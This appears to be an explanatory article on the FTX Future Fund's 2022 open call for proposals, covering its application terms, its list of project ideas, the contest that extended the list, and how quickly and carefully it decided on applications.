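# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 open call for proposals and its published list of project ideas

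## The Future Fund and the terms of its open call

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments during 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened on 28 February 2022 and on the same day announced an open call, which invited anyone with a suitable project to apply for money by 21 March. The fund received more than 1,700 applications through the call and accepted 69. Its four founding staff members, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan, published the terms in a post called *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) and answered questions in the comments for months afterwards. Several of the rules appear only in those answers.

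### The money and the people

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas. Its customers traded digital currencies and contracts based on them. Its founder and chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had decided at 20 to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it, and had worked as a trader before starting the company. Fortune (2022) reported that a fundraising round in January 2022 valued FTX at $32 billion.

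The FTX Foundation, the company's charitable arm, was a year older than the Future Fund. In *The FTX Foundation for charitable giving*, Bankman-Fried (2021) pledged it 1% of FTX's fee revenue and planned to let the exchange's users vote on where the money went. The foundation later started a climate programme and a fellowship in the Bahamas, according to the encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the discussion board where the fund also posted its announcement. In February 2022 the foundation added a programme for global poverty and animal welfare, alongside the Future Fund.

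The Future Fund's staff made its decisions, without a vote by users. The foundation behind it was funded mainly by Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. According to Blockworks, in *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, Ellison was co-chief executive of Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, Wang was FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Singh was FTX's head of engineering. The fund had no large donor from outside the senior ranks of these two closely linked companies.

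Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, had earlier made grants at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder in the same field. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism (Fortune, 2022). The fund had no specialist in charge of any one subject. During the call, the team had only its four original members, though Avital Balwit had joined by June. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach*, Beckstead (2022) explained that such a small team could handle so much money because it regularly consulted more than a dozen outside advisers. He particularly thanked Open Philanthropy's staff.

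### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

Effective altruism is a philosophy and a movement concerned with how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Much of the case for it rests on the number of people who could live in the future. Bankman-Fried tweeted on the day of the launch that billions of people are alive today, but trillions could live great lives if the present generation leaves them a better world. By that reasoning, an event that wiped out humanity or permanently ruined its prospects would be worse than its immediate death toll suggests, because the good lives that might have followed would also be lost. Longtermists call such dangers existential risks. By their arithmetic, even a small reduction in one of these risks can outweigh a large and certain benefit to people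 alive today. Critics can reject more than one step of the argument, for instance by doubting that anyone can predict which actions will lower such a risk.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through technical research or policy. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A mathematician who studies how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal works on alignment, while a lawyer who drafts rules for AI companies works on AI safety but not alignment.

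The announcement listed the safe development of AI first among the fund's areas of interest, which also included catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself. Beckstead told a commenter that the order meant nothing and that the staff disagreed among themselves about priorities. In the same reply, he said that the fund had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biology than in economic growth. Animal welfare projects were outside the fund's remit unless an applicant could show that a project was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

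### What the fund added to Open Philanthropy

Before 2022, people seeking money for AI safety were likely to look first to Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* (Lindmark, 2022) estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied about 60% of all effective altruist funding, and that GiveWell, a charity evaluator that concentrates on global health, supplied another 20%. By the same estimate, the two together gave some $400 million a year, much of it for global health. These figures are rough, and Lindmark called them "napkin math", but they explain the excitement about a new fund that planned to spend at least $100 million in a year on the long-term future alone, which was a large addition to a small field.

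One commenter asked what a second funder with similar interests would contribute, since Open Philanthropy already seemed to have more money than good projects to spend it on. Beckstead replied on 4 March that the fund's work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that the two shared a very similar worldview. He hoped that the fund's different methods (an open call, a published list of project ideas and a scheme for delegating grants to outsiders) would start projects that would not otherwise have happened. He also agreed with another commenter that the field would gain from having more people to assess and make grants.

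The fund gave AI safety applicants a new place to apply for funding and added staff time to review proposals, but it did not offer a different view of which research was worth doing. Some of the people it consulted worked for the older funder.

### Who could apply, and for how much

The FTX Future Fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Both figures covered all its funding for the year, and it announced no separate budget for the open call. By June the call accounted for about a fifth of the $132 million in grants and investments that the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in its first progress update.

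Applicants had three weeks, until midnight Pacific Time on 21 March. Non-profit and for-profit organisations were equally welcome if they shared the fund's mission, but Beckstead said the fund would like equity in any company it paid to do something profitable. Professionals and academics could apply as individuals, and the fund was open to paying for research as well as new organisations. Applicants could submit several proposals. The fund kept applications private and claimed no rights to inventions or writings that came out of the work. It said it respected grantees' autonomy, and the version of *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) on its own website promised not to micromanage them. The announcement mentioned only quick responses, but elsewhere the fund said it aimed to make most decisions within 14 days.

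The fund set no upper limit on requests, but it said on the application page that it would not accept applications for less than $100,000, to divide the work among funders and keep its own staff focused. At least one prospective applicant missed this rule and asked whether the fund would consider something like $5,000 for a few months of research. Another commenter pointed him to the rule. The minimum did not apply to awards, since six of the eventual grants from the call were for less than $50,000.

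The $100,000 minimum mattered a good deal for AI safety, because the field includes students and independent researchers who needed only a few months' living costs and could not honestly ask for that much. The questioner already knew of the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate funder that handled such small requests. The Future Fund also made small grants, some under $2,000, but people could not apply for these through the open call.

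Colleges and universities could claim indirect costs, or overheads, of up to 10% of a project's direct costs, the same limit that Open Philanthropy used. Universities usually add a percentage to researchers' grants to cover these costs, which include buildings and administration. Ramakrishnan at first told a questioner only that overheads were eligible, and Beckstead specified the limit a few hours later. On a project with $500,000 of direct costs, a university could claim $50,000, compared with $200,000 at a rate of 40%.

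The cap applied only to universities. Charles He, a commenter who put his confidence at 80%, suggested that this was because universities charge their standard rates, which he put at 25% to 40% or higher, on nearly every grant, but many will accept less from a donor whose published policy sets a lower rate for all applicants. Researchers can then show the public cap to their administration. With a company or a charity, the funder can simply discuss the budget.

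### The application form

Applicants filled in a Google Form that the FTX Future Fund had set up on FTX's account. The fund asked for a 100-word description of the project, its area of interest, and the most impressive thing the applicant had done in their entire career. Applicants could attach further documents. One applicant praised the process for being simple, while two others reported that the form rejected their answers as too large.

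Another question was how many dollars a year the project could "plausibly productively use at maximum scale". This reflected the fund's particular interest in massively scalable projects, its term for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. One applicant asked in the thread whether the figure meant revenue, grant money or the value of the social benefit, and got no reply there. The wording suggests that it meant spending. Even so, the question is easier for someone who plans to manufacture protective equipment than for someone who plans to prove theorems about alignment, where a few more good researchers may help but there may be no productive way to spend a hundred million dollars. The announcement did not say that a small answer would count against an applicant.

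The form also asked new organisations for a one-minute video. On the day of the launch a commenter asked what counted as new, and within an hour Beckstead reworded the instruction to specify organisations less than 12 months old. Applicants were to post the video as an unlisted YouTube link and follow the video guidelines of Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests in start-up companies. The short pitch, founder's record, video and question about eventual size made the form look much more like an application to a start-up investor than one to a research council, which would normally want a long methods section and a detailed budget.

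Some applicants could not open the form because their institutions' security settings blocked Google Forms that accept file uploads. Beckstead suggested using a different Google account. In June the fund said that if it ran another call, it would consider asking applicants to write more concretely about what they would do and to disclose more about their other funding and pending applications.

### Missing paperwork

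University administrators could not establish who the funder was. Before a university accepts a grant, its research office normally records the donor's legal name, address and charitable status. The fund had not put these details where applicants could easily find them. Its website directed questions to the comments under the announcement, so requests for the details accumulated there.

On 9 March an applicant asked for a postal address because their university wanted one, and two days later Beckstead supplied an address in Berkeley, California. On 17 March, four days before the deadline, an applicant from the University of California, Berkeley asked for the foundation's full name and its charitable status in the Bahamas. That same day Beckstead told someone else that, depending on the case, the money might come from a non-profit called FTX Foundation Inc, from a board member's donor-advised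 fund (a charitable account from which a donor recommends grants), or from some other entity if it was an investment.

The trouble continued after the call closed. An operations manager at the University of California, Santa Cruz asked on 31 March for proof of the foundation's legal existence and charitable status, and posted the request again on 10 May. In June the University of California, Irvine reported that it could not confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status in the United States. Irvine explained that state tax law and university policy required this confirmation, and that without it the university could submit proposals only at its full overhead rate. A university willing to accept the 10% cap therefore could not do so without the confirmation. Ramakrishnan answered the next day with a private message.

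The commenter who had explained the cap thought that the lack of this information had blocked applications, but the thread doesn't show that it did. Santa Cruz had already submitted its proposal when it first asked, and no administrator said that a project had missed the deadline because it lacked a document. The exchanges do show that the fund had prepared better for individuals and start-ups than for large institutions, even though it had expressly invited academics.

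### A test of a funding model

The fund presented the call as an experiment. Its primary goal for 2022 was to carry out "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". A funding model here is a way of finding and choosing projects, and the fund wanted one that could produce a lot with little staff time. It began with decentralised methods, in which people outside the fund propose projects or choose grants, partly because these were quick to try and partly because outsiders might notice what the staff had missed.

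The open call was the first of these methods. In June, the fund described the idea as telling people what it was trying to do, giving them many examples of projects they could launch, making applying fast and easy, and spreading the word on Twitter. It hoped to reach founders in neighbouring circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but had never worked on the subject. It also hoped that people already in effective altruism would propose something more ambitious than usual. Ease and speed were also part of the test's design, because if few good projects appeared, the fund could rule out a difficult application process as the reason.

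Beckstead and colleagues said in advance that they would continue or expand any model that worked well. If a bold experiment failed, they hoped to come away strongly convinced that they should try "something entirely different". If the decentralised methods failed in general, they would shift towards funder-led projects, in which staff would recruit founders directly or build new organisations in-house. They had not decided whether to hold a second call. On 11 March, Beckstead thought there would probably be more calls but said that this depended partly on how the first one went. This uncertainty gave applicants a reason to apply by the deadline even if their proposals were not ready.

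The fund deserves credit for committing itself to this much before any application arrived. But "decisive" was a strong word for the design. The announcement gave no number of good projects, or of staff hours per grant, that would count as success. The fund published its fuller list of hoped-for outcomes only in June, with its verdicts already attached. It also did not describe any comparison group for the call. A commenter on the June update suggested scoring every application, funding those above a line, and some years later comparing the projects just above the line with those just below it. Because the two groups would have been nearly equally promising at the start, a later difference between them could reasonably be attributed to the money.

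The deadline weakened the test too. Another commenter doubted that three weeks was long enough for someone outside the movement, perhaps with a full-time job, to hear of the call and work out a fundable plan. This seems right, because people who already worked on AI safety had ideas ready and colleagues to tell them about the fund, while newcomers had neither. A shortage of newcomers among the good applications would therefore be weak evidence that none existed. Two days before the deadline, a commenter raised a third worry, that a small team judging many brief proposals quickly might rely on the reputation of the applicant or the institution. He conceded that this might be partly rational, but thought it would favour those who already had money.

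The fund also gave money by two other routes. One was regranting, a parallel programme in which outside individuals received budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars at launch, and recommended grants from them. According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), staff screened these recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable purpose, and left the search for projects to the regrantors.

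Staff-led grants were grants that the fund's staff found and made outside the open call and regranting. The fund did not consider them a test of a new model because Beckstead had long done this kind of grantmaking at Open Philanthropy.

The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, as Reynolds reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

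## The list of project ideas and the contest to extend it

The Future Fund's website listed projects the fund wanted someone to launch, with a short description of each. Applicants to the open call could take up one of these ideas or propose their own. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, said in its report on the launch that there were more than 37 ideas. The fund called the page a longlist and said it was not exhaustive.

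The list grouped the ideas under the fund's ten areas of interest. Besides AI, biorisk and the other subjects named in the announcement, these included epistemic institutions, space governance, empowering exceptional people, "values and reflective processes", and research that could help the fund improve. Readers copied at least 26 of the ideas while the page was up, nearly all with a full description. None of those 26 is an AI alignment project, but the ideas the fund accepted in a public contest in March 2022 show more clearly what it wanted in AI.

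### How the fund described a project

When the Future Fund (2022) asked the public for more ideas, it offered one of its own as a model, the "early detection center", which it listed under biorisk and described in four sentences and fewer than 90 words. The fund first explained that a new pathogen has already spread widely by the time anyone notices it, as Covid-19 had, and that earlier detection would leave more time to respond. It then noted that existing systems look almost exclusively for known pathogens. Finally, it proposed a system that takes samples from sources such as wastewater or travellers and "performs a full metagenomic scan for anything that could be dangerous".

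The metagenomic scan would let such a centre find something new. An ordinary PCR test, like those used for Covid-19, copies a stretch of genetic code chosen in advance, so it can't detect a virus that lacks that stretch. In a metagenomic scan, the laboratory reads the genetic material of everything in the sample, and software compares the fragments with databases of known organisms. Staff can then investigate a fragment that resembles a dangerous virus, or an unfamiliar fragment that becomes more common every week.

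Even a modestly earlier warning could matter a great deal. If infections double every three days, a warning 15 days earlier comes when there are 1/32 as many infections.

The fund left applicants to work out how many sites the system needed, what it should cost, who should receive the warnings, and how to tell a threat from the harmless microbes in any sewer. One contest entrant, MaxG, later proposed a portable version for remote places and medium-sized airports, where one or two people would sequence samples on site and send only the data to a centre.

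### Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe

The fund imagined a team of vaccine and treatment developers with factories on standby and preparations in place for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test whether a vaccine works. These trials are faster than ordinary ones, where researchers must wait for enough participants to catch the disease by chance. The team would develop, test and produce hundreds of millions of doses within weeks or months of a new pathogen appearing.

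Speed of this kind also depends on regulators. Mackenzie Arnold, who won a prize in the contest, pointed out that agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration apply a fixed set of criteria to medical countermeasures. In a catastrophe, those criteria could block a drug whose risks are minor compared with the disease. Arnold proposed research, advocacy or legal challenges to create alternative rules for such cases.

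Other ideas concerned survival and recovery after a disaster. The fund wanted survivors of a nuclear war or a worst-case pandemic to have the tools, skills and knowledge to rebuild industry. It was especially keen on "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to recreate key industrial technology using only what survivors would have. It also wanted someone to demonstrate that food production could expand rapidly in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

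The fund also wanted governments and philanthropists to have an easy way to buy coal mines and retire them, and was interested in other ways of leaving fossil fuels in the ground. It argued that a society recovering from collapse would find it much harder to industrialise again if fossil fuels were scarce. Someone concerned only with climate change might support the same purchase, but would have less reason to care whether survivors could still get at the coal.

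### Forecasts, expert surveys and publications

Several ideas were meant to give the public and policymakers better estimates of what was true or likely. The fund wanted new prediction markets that could win regulatory approval and attract many users. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and sells for 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The fund was particularly interested in questions about its own priorities, including how AI would develop.

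"Forecasting Our World in Data" was a more precise request. The fund wanted someone to choose 100 of the most important charts from Our World in Data, a website that tracks long-term trends in subjects such as health and technology. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, would then be employed to extend each chart by 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years. Each of the 500 forecasts would give probabilities for a range of outcomes.

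The fund also worried that forecasters might answer questions that no decision-maker needed answered. In "forecasting that will affect important decisions", it asked for projects with a good plan for finding questions that mattered to thoughtful officials or large funders. It also suggested a "superforecasting institute" where excellent forecasters could work full-time, with prizes and fellowships to reward good work.

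"Expert polling for everything" would have shown how opinion was distributed among leading experts on the most important and most publicly disputed questions in their fields. As examples it liked, the fund cited the IGM Economic Experts Panel, a standing panel of economists, and a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. It wanted permanent panels in economics, philosophy, computer science, physics, biology and history, and suggested that customers might pay for the results. If the project worked, people would no longer need to argue about what experts believed.

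The most complex idea combined surveys with prediction markets, and the fund credited it to a comment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Each year, a survey would ask whether certain policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier had been mistakes. Traders would bet on the answers to future surveys, such as whether people in 2045 would think that governments had done too little about climate change between 2015 and 2025. An opponent of a policy could then cite a market forecast that people would come to regret it. The fund suggested running a few surveys first, then opening a market on the next year's survey, and only then opening markets on surveys further in the future. Even a perfect market would predict later opinion of a policy, which may not reflect the policy's effects.

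"Cost-benefit analysis for everything" would have applied a common standard to major categories of government spending and philanthropy. The fund offered to pay an organisation to analyse every programme that took more than 1% of the US federal budget, publish clear results, and campaign to move money between programmes until an extra dollar would do the same amount of good in each.

The fund also wanted new newspapers and magazines on threats to the long-term future, and a publishing house with its own researchers and fact-checkers. The publisher would put influence ahead of profit, so it could offer books free or nearly free and pay larger advances than usual.

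### People, institutions and effective altruism

The fund also imagined a worldwide search for gifted adolescents, especially those born into poverty, who would receive full scholarships to accelerated programmes. It wanted fellowships that would free people to work on pressing problems, as well as new summer courses, schools and colleges. It was open to a wholly new university because it thought academia had become too incremental and preoccupied with status. For example, it doubted that existing institutions would give a great answer, without appealing to authority, if asked whether the present century really was the most important one.

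In politics, the fund supported campaigns for high-skilled immigration to the United States and for alternative voting methods such as approval voting, which lets voters mark as many candidates as they like. It also welcomed new political jurisdictions that would experiment with government. One proposal was a mock constitutional convention on how to govern space settlement. CryptoPotato called "demographic decline" one of the more ambitious subjects.

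Other ideas concerned effective altruism itself. The fund wanted competitors to well-known organisations in the movement, including GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. It wanted companies to handle legal work, immigration, payroll and offices for new projects, because it thought a shortage of capable operations staff was holding those projects back. It also asked for proposals to make the movement more diverse, and offered money for blogs, video channels, films and documentaries.

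### Reading the fund's priorities from its list

The list is good evidence of what the staff were willing to encourage in public, and of the reasons they gave. It showed that the fund took rare disasters seriously, liked numerical forecasts, and was happy to pay for institutions that didn't yet exist. Elsewhere on its website, the fund was explicit that it tolerated failure. CryptoPotato quoted its advice that "It's okay if you think your project will probably fail", provided that success would be valuable enough.

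The list is much weaker evidence of how the fund ranked its priorities. The fund gave no budgets and described each project in a paragraph or so, whether it needed $200,000 or $200 million. Forecasting and publishing account for more of the 26 copied ideas than biosecurity does, but the people who copied them may have chosen what suited their own plans. Even a complete count would be misleading, because some subjects divide more easily into separate projects. A funder can easily describe ten forecasting websites, but if it wants new mathematical ideas about alignment, it may have to describe the problem and wait for applicants.

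The list also included areas in which the FTX Future Fund had only a tentative interest. The fund later described space governance as "very exploratory" and said it had offered ideas there to see whether interesting proposals came back. It received fewer than it had hoped. By contrast, by June it had made more grants in AI than in any other area. Beckstead's replies on the forum, where he singled out AI and biology, were a better guide to the fund's priorities for applicants than the number of project ideas in each area.

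The list was not exhaustive, so a project's absence from it did not mean that the fund would have refused the project.

### The contest for new ideas

Beckstead and colleagues launched the Project Ideas Competition on the same day as the fund. Entrants had one week, until 7 March, to submit ideas. The fund offered $5,000, or more in exceptional cases, for each idea it liked enough to add to its website. Entrants had to follow the format of the existing descriptions, and could either post their ideas publicly as comments on the EA Forum or submit them privately through a form.

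The fund hoped to improve its list and find out whether prizes would stimulate creative ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 214* publicised the contest to the blog's wider readership, but only the day before it closed.

The contest drew close to 1,000 submissions, about twice as many as the fund expected. In *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, Beckstead (2022) announced six winners and 15 honourable mentions, with $1,000 for each honourable mention. He gave another $5,000 to Fin Moorhouse for a separate list of effective altruism projects, which included a zoomable timeline of the universe and a Spanish translation of *The Precipice*. The awards totalled $50,000.

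Three of the six winning ideas concerned AI. The others were Arnold's proposal on emergency regulation, a virtual institute for independent researchers, and a service to translate effective altruist writing. Kat Woods, another entrant, also proposed translation at scale and received an honourable mention. Jan Kulveit, a commenter, warned that translation could do harm if people treated it as enough to start a movement in another country. He thought the scarce resource was a highly competent local group that could work out what effective altruism meant in its own setting. His objection applies to many short project descriptions, because the same description can fit a good project or a bad one, depending on who carries it out.

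Beckstead was surprised that no idea seemed exceptional enough to earn more than $5,000. He and his colleagues already knew most of the ideas they liked, and entries were useful mainly for reminding them of a forgotten project or explaining a project clearly. They had expected to add five to ten ideas, so the number of winners didn't disappoint them, but the judging took significant work. By June, the FTX Future Fund had concluded that the contest and its public suggestion forms had given it less useful information than it had hoped, and had discontinued the forms.

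Beckstead advised future entrants to make concrete proposals, which he had found much more useful than suggestions that somebody should "do research on X". He also wanted a clear reason why ordinary businesses would not already provide the service, and complained about a common type of entry he called "X for EAs", a normal commercial service offered to effective altruists. He wanted more projects that would improve the long-term future directly, and fewer that only promoted effective altruism or longtermism. Two of his six winners, the translation service and the researchers' institute, mainly served the movement and people close to it.

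Forum users voted on the public entries, but their votes did not predict the winners. A commenter under the announcement compared the awards with each entry's karma, the forum's score for votes:

| Group of public entries | Average karma | Lowest karma |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three winners | 20 | 18 |
| Nine honourable mentions | 39 | 16 |
| 21 entries with the most karma | 52 | 38 |

None of the three winners was among the 75 entries with the most karma, but eight of the nine honourable mentions were. The commenter suggested that popular demand might have influenced the judges' choice of honourable mentions.

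Three winners are too few for a firm conclusion about the judges, and the votes were a poor measure of quality. Half of the winning ideas came in privately, so nobody could vote on them. Early public entries also had more time to collect votes, and readers were unlikely to reach the bottom of such a long page. At one point, the oldest entry was also the most popular. In it, a user called Pablo proposed that outsiders evaluate past grants by longtermist funders, including the Future Fund's own. The entry received an honourable mention.

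### The AI ideas that won

Marc-Everin Carauleanu proposed an organisation that would supply training data for any promising alignment experiment. Machine-learning researchers need many suitable examples, which can be difficult and expensive to obtain, and Carauleanu hoped that free access to data would attract more of them to alignment. He based the idea on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that had accelerated research on computer vision.

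Elizabeth Barnes proposed something narrower, a company to collect high-quality data from people. Many alignment methods depend on human judgements about difficult material, such as whether a criticism of an argument is sound or how to divide a hard question into easier ones. The company would put quality above cost, follow complicated instructions and return results quickly. Some alignment teams were managing their own contractors because existing data companies did not fully meet their needs. A specialist company could save these teams time and be ready to check large amounts of material quickly at a critical moment in the development of AI.

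Barnes also argued that if good data were easier to get, more AI companies might improve their products through better human guidance rather than by training larger models with more computing power. Barnes thought this would do more for alignment. Beckstead said the fund would probably add only one of the two data proposals to its site, or merge them.

Mark Xu won with a request for detailed stories about the future that begin in the present and follow realistic technological trends, with several new technologies developing together in a global economy. Xu hoped such stories would help readers feel, not just understand abstractly, that this might be the most important century. Writing one can also expose gaps in a forecast, because the writer has to decide what happens between the present and the predicted outcome. But vivid detail can make an unlikely sequence of events feel probable, so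 a reader would need some other reason to believe it.

Three honourable mentions dealt with how society should handle advanced AI. Toby Shevlane wanted better tools for structured access, in which outsiders can use and study a model while its owner controls what they can do with it. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let customers use online without handing over the model. Structured access can prevent misuse, but it may also prevent outside researchers from examining a model closely enough to find its faults. Shevlane thought better tools could give researchers more freedom without much additional risk, and proposed a fellowship for engineers to build and openly release them.

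Rumtin Sepasspour proposed support for whistleblowers, such as an employee who sees a company building highly capable AI without safety measures, or an official who sees a government greatly increasing some other existential risk. Speaking out could end their careers. Sepasspour suggested financial compensation, legal protection and a clear way for their warnings to have some effect.

A user called Zdgroff proposed an organisation to protect digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be capable of experiences such as suffering. The organisation could seek protections in constitutions, company charters and AI safety laws. Zdgroff accepted that it would first need thorough research into how to identify digital suffering.

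Beckstead announced all these awards on 24 March, three days after the open call closed. Applicants could have read the public entries on the forum before the deadline, but they could not have known which ones would win. The winning AI ideas are therefore evidence of what the fund wanted by late March, but they can't explain which AI proposals it received through the call.

### Testing the human-data idea

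Two recent graduates later used grants from the Future Fund's regrantors to spend about half a summer investigating whether anyone needed the company that Barnes had described (L Rudolf L and Putz, 2022, *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*). They interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom did work that required human data. To avoid polite encouragement, they first asked about the biggest obstacles in each person's work, without mentioning data, and then asked what the person had already done about any data problems.

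They did find frustration with data collection. One person at OpenAI estimated that the team behind WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, had spent about 60% of its effort on collecting data. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, spent about 15 hours a week on this work and would have happily handed it over. Another researcher's team would have paid roughly three times its current rate for much better data.

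Despite this frustration, the pair found no gap large enough to justify a new company. Surge AI, a commercial firm, already recruited people to produce and label data, and most of the researchers who used it were fairly satisfied. The researcher who would have paid triple had not yet tried it. Much of the remaining difficulty came from working with people, who are slower and less predictable than software, and a new supplier would have faced the same problem. The largest AI companies also had their own data teams or were building them. The pair gave up the idea, though they still thought it had been reasonable for the fund to advocate it.

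Barnes's proposal had given a reason why the market was failing, as Beckstead had requested. The reason was plausible, but it took customer interviews to find out that it was too weak to support a business. At about the time the pair published their findings, Beckstead thanked a post's author and said that the fund had removed "this project" from its page in response (*All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*). He probably meant the human-data company, since the timing and subject fit, but he did not name the project.

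### Did the list shape what people proposed?

The FTX Future Fund said in June that it had funded a number of applications closely related to its project ideas. It believed the list had "played a major role" in shaping two projects it named, and in "a couple of other cases". Apollo Academic Surveys received $250,000 to collect the views of academic experts in many fields and publish them free online, which is very close to the list's idea of "expert polling for everything". Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting company, took up another idea from the list, "Forecasting Our World in Data", under the same name.

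These cases are the strongest evidence that the list influenced applicants, because the fund had read the applications and the projects match the list's descriptions in unusual detail. But the fund did not explain how it reached this judgement or say whether the applicants had considered similar work before they saw the list. If there were two unnamed cases, the list strongly shaped about four of the 69 funded applications, or 6%.

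Other grants resembled listed ideas without any such statement from the fund:

| Listed idea | Similar project | Amount | Route |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Early detection center | SecureBio, whose plans included an early warning system | $1.2 million | Open call |
| Talent search | Ray Amjad's organisation to find top young students | $300,000 | Open call |
| Forecasting Our World in Data | Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting | $2 million | Regranting |
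| Prediction markets | Manifold Markets, a play-money platform | $1 million | Regranting |
| US high-skill immigration | Policy research at the Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | Regranting |

A funded project's resemblance to an idea on the list is, on its own, weak evidence that the list prompted it. The fund chose ideas that already interested people in its circles, and some of those people would have applied for money to pursue them anyway. The fund also chose the winners, so its grants would tend to match its list even if no applicant had read it. The fund said the open call had introduced it to biosecurity projects on protective equipment, ways to sterilise pathogens, and the Biological Weapons Convention. It described these projects as related to its project ideas and areas of interest, but did not say the list had inspired them.

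Applicants' statements about where their plans came from, or drafts from before 28 February, would be stronger evidence. Without these, it is hard to tell applicants who changed their plans from those who changed only their wording. The second group was probably large, since the fund complained that many applications seemed "relatively shoehorned" into its areas of interest. Still, the fund judged that the list had worked about as well as expected, and was more disappointed by the response to its call for massively scalable projects.

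## The promise of quick decisions and how far it was kept

The Future Fund aimed to decide most applications to the open call within 14 days. By its own account, it decided about 88% in roughly that time, while the other 12%, about 200 applications, took longer. A few applicants were still waiting seven weeks after the call closed. One critic treated the 14 days as a deadline the fund had missed, but Beckstead maintained that what happened had closely matched what the fund wrote.

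### What the fund promised

In the announcement, Beckstead and colleagues said they aimed to respond quickly and to keep applicants posted on when to expect a final decision. On its website, the fund wrote, "We aim to arrive at decisions on most proposals within 14 days", and added in brackets that more complex cases might need more time. Beckstead quoted this passage to the critic in the comments under his May post on the fund's approach to grantmaking.

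The fund said it would probably approve a request within a week if it was for less than $1 million and the staff understood it, liked it and saw no potential for major downsides. If they saw no easy path to a strong fit, they would sometimes reject it quickly. If they needed only a little more information, they would arrange a call. Larger grants, and grants that affected whole communities, would have "a customized process", for which the fund gave no time limit. The fund also said it tried to avoid processes that take months and leave people unsure when they will get an answer.

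The fund aimed to decide "most" proposals in 14 days but did not guarantee every applicant an answer by a set date. Out of 1,700 applicants, it could have kept 800 waiting longer and still met that aim. The one-week figure was looser still, because it depended on whether the staff understood and liked a proposal, which applicants could not know until they had their answer.

The fund also left it unclear when the 14 days began. Ivy Babbitt, who applied on 19 March, counted from that day and expected news by 2 April. Another applicant, Brenner, counted from the closing date. Someone who applied on the day of the launch would expect news by 14 March under the first method and by 4 April under the second.

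On either count, 14 days was quick for this field. EA Funds, the group of smaller funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, promised Infrastructure Fund applicants a decision within six weeks and said it typically took three. Its Animal Welfare Fund published a decision date for each round, which fell 40 days after the application deadline. Applicants could plan around these terms, though they were less attractive.

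The best example of why speed can matter comes from the regranting programme. According to the Future Fund, a regrantor came across a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work full-time on biosecurity policy. Leach also had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he chose biosecurity. The fund usually approved regrants within 72 hours, but the open call took longer because staff had to judge the projects themselves.

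### How the fund reviewed applications

Beckstead described the fund's review procedure on 10 May, during a wider debate about careless spending in effective altruism. He wrote that some people seemed to think the fund's method of approving grants was roughly "YOLO #sendit", internet slang for sending the money and hoping for the best.

Two people read every application to the open call, about 3,400 readings in total. Beckstead did not say how many of these the fund's own staff did. If the four of them had done them all, each would have had about 850 to do between the launch and 4 April, or 24 a day without a day off. However, the Future Fund said it could reject a large majority of applications quickly because they were not very focused on its goals or areas of interest. It could also approve some of the most obvious successes very quickly. Borderline applications took up much of the staff's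 time.

If a proposal survived the early reading, staff recommended it and screened it for red flags. Colleagues discussed any possible problems in dedicated Slack channels. They considered legal trouble, bad publicity, interference with the work of other effective altruist funders, and damage to "community health", which broadly means trust and good relations among people in the movement. Beckstead said they usually found a way to make a good grant, and that these discussions often improved it and reduced its risks.

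Technical experts then reviewed the proposal if needed. For most grants from the open call, two or more subject specialists read the application in addition to its first two readers. Another staff member had to endorse the grant, and someone gave final sign-off after an independent review. A typical successful application therefore had at least four readers. It may not have had a different reader for every step, since Beckstead did not say whether a first reader could also give the later endorsement.

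This procedure was more careful than the fund's critics imagined, and the small team could manage it largely because it had a dozen or more outside advisers. The staff could send a mathematician's proposal on alignment, for instance, to someone who knew the subject. But the advisers did not take over most of the work. In June, the Future Fund said that if it held another call, it would consider relying more on external contractors or regrantors and less on its own team.

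Ferenc Huszár, a commenter, objected that the fund had said it couldn't give feedback on so many applications, yet apparently believed it could allocate between $100 million and $1 billion well by judging thousands of proposals in two weeks. He doubted that both could be true in the long run. Beckstead replied that the fund did not plan to spend all its money through this process without a larger team. The open call had so far distributed considerably less than $100 million, and larger or more complex grants often took longer than two weeks to investigate.

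That answers the point about money, but Huszár had also complained that applicants couldn't tell whether anyone had spent more than a minute on their proposals. Beckstead's description does not settle this, because two readers could each spend an hour on an application or only glance at its first paragraph.

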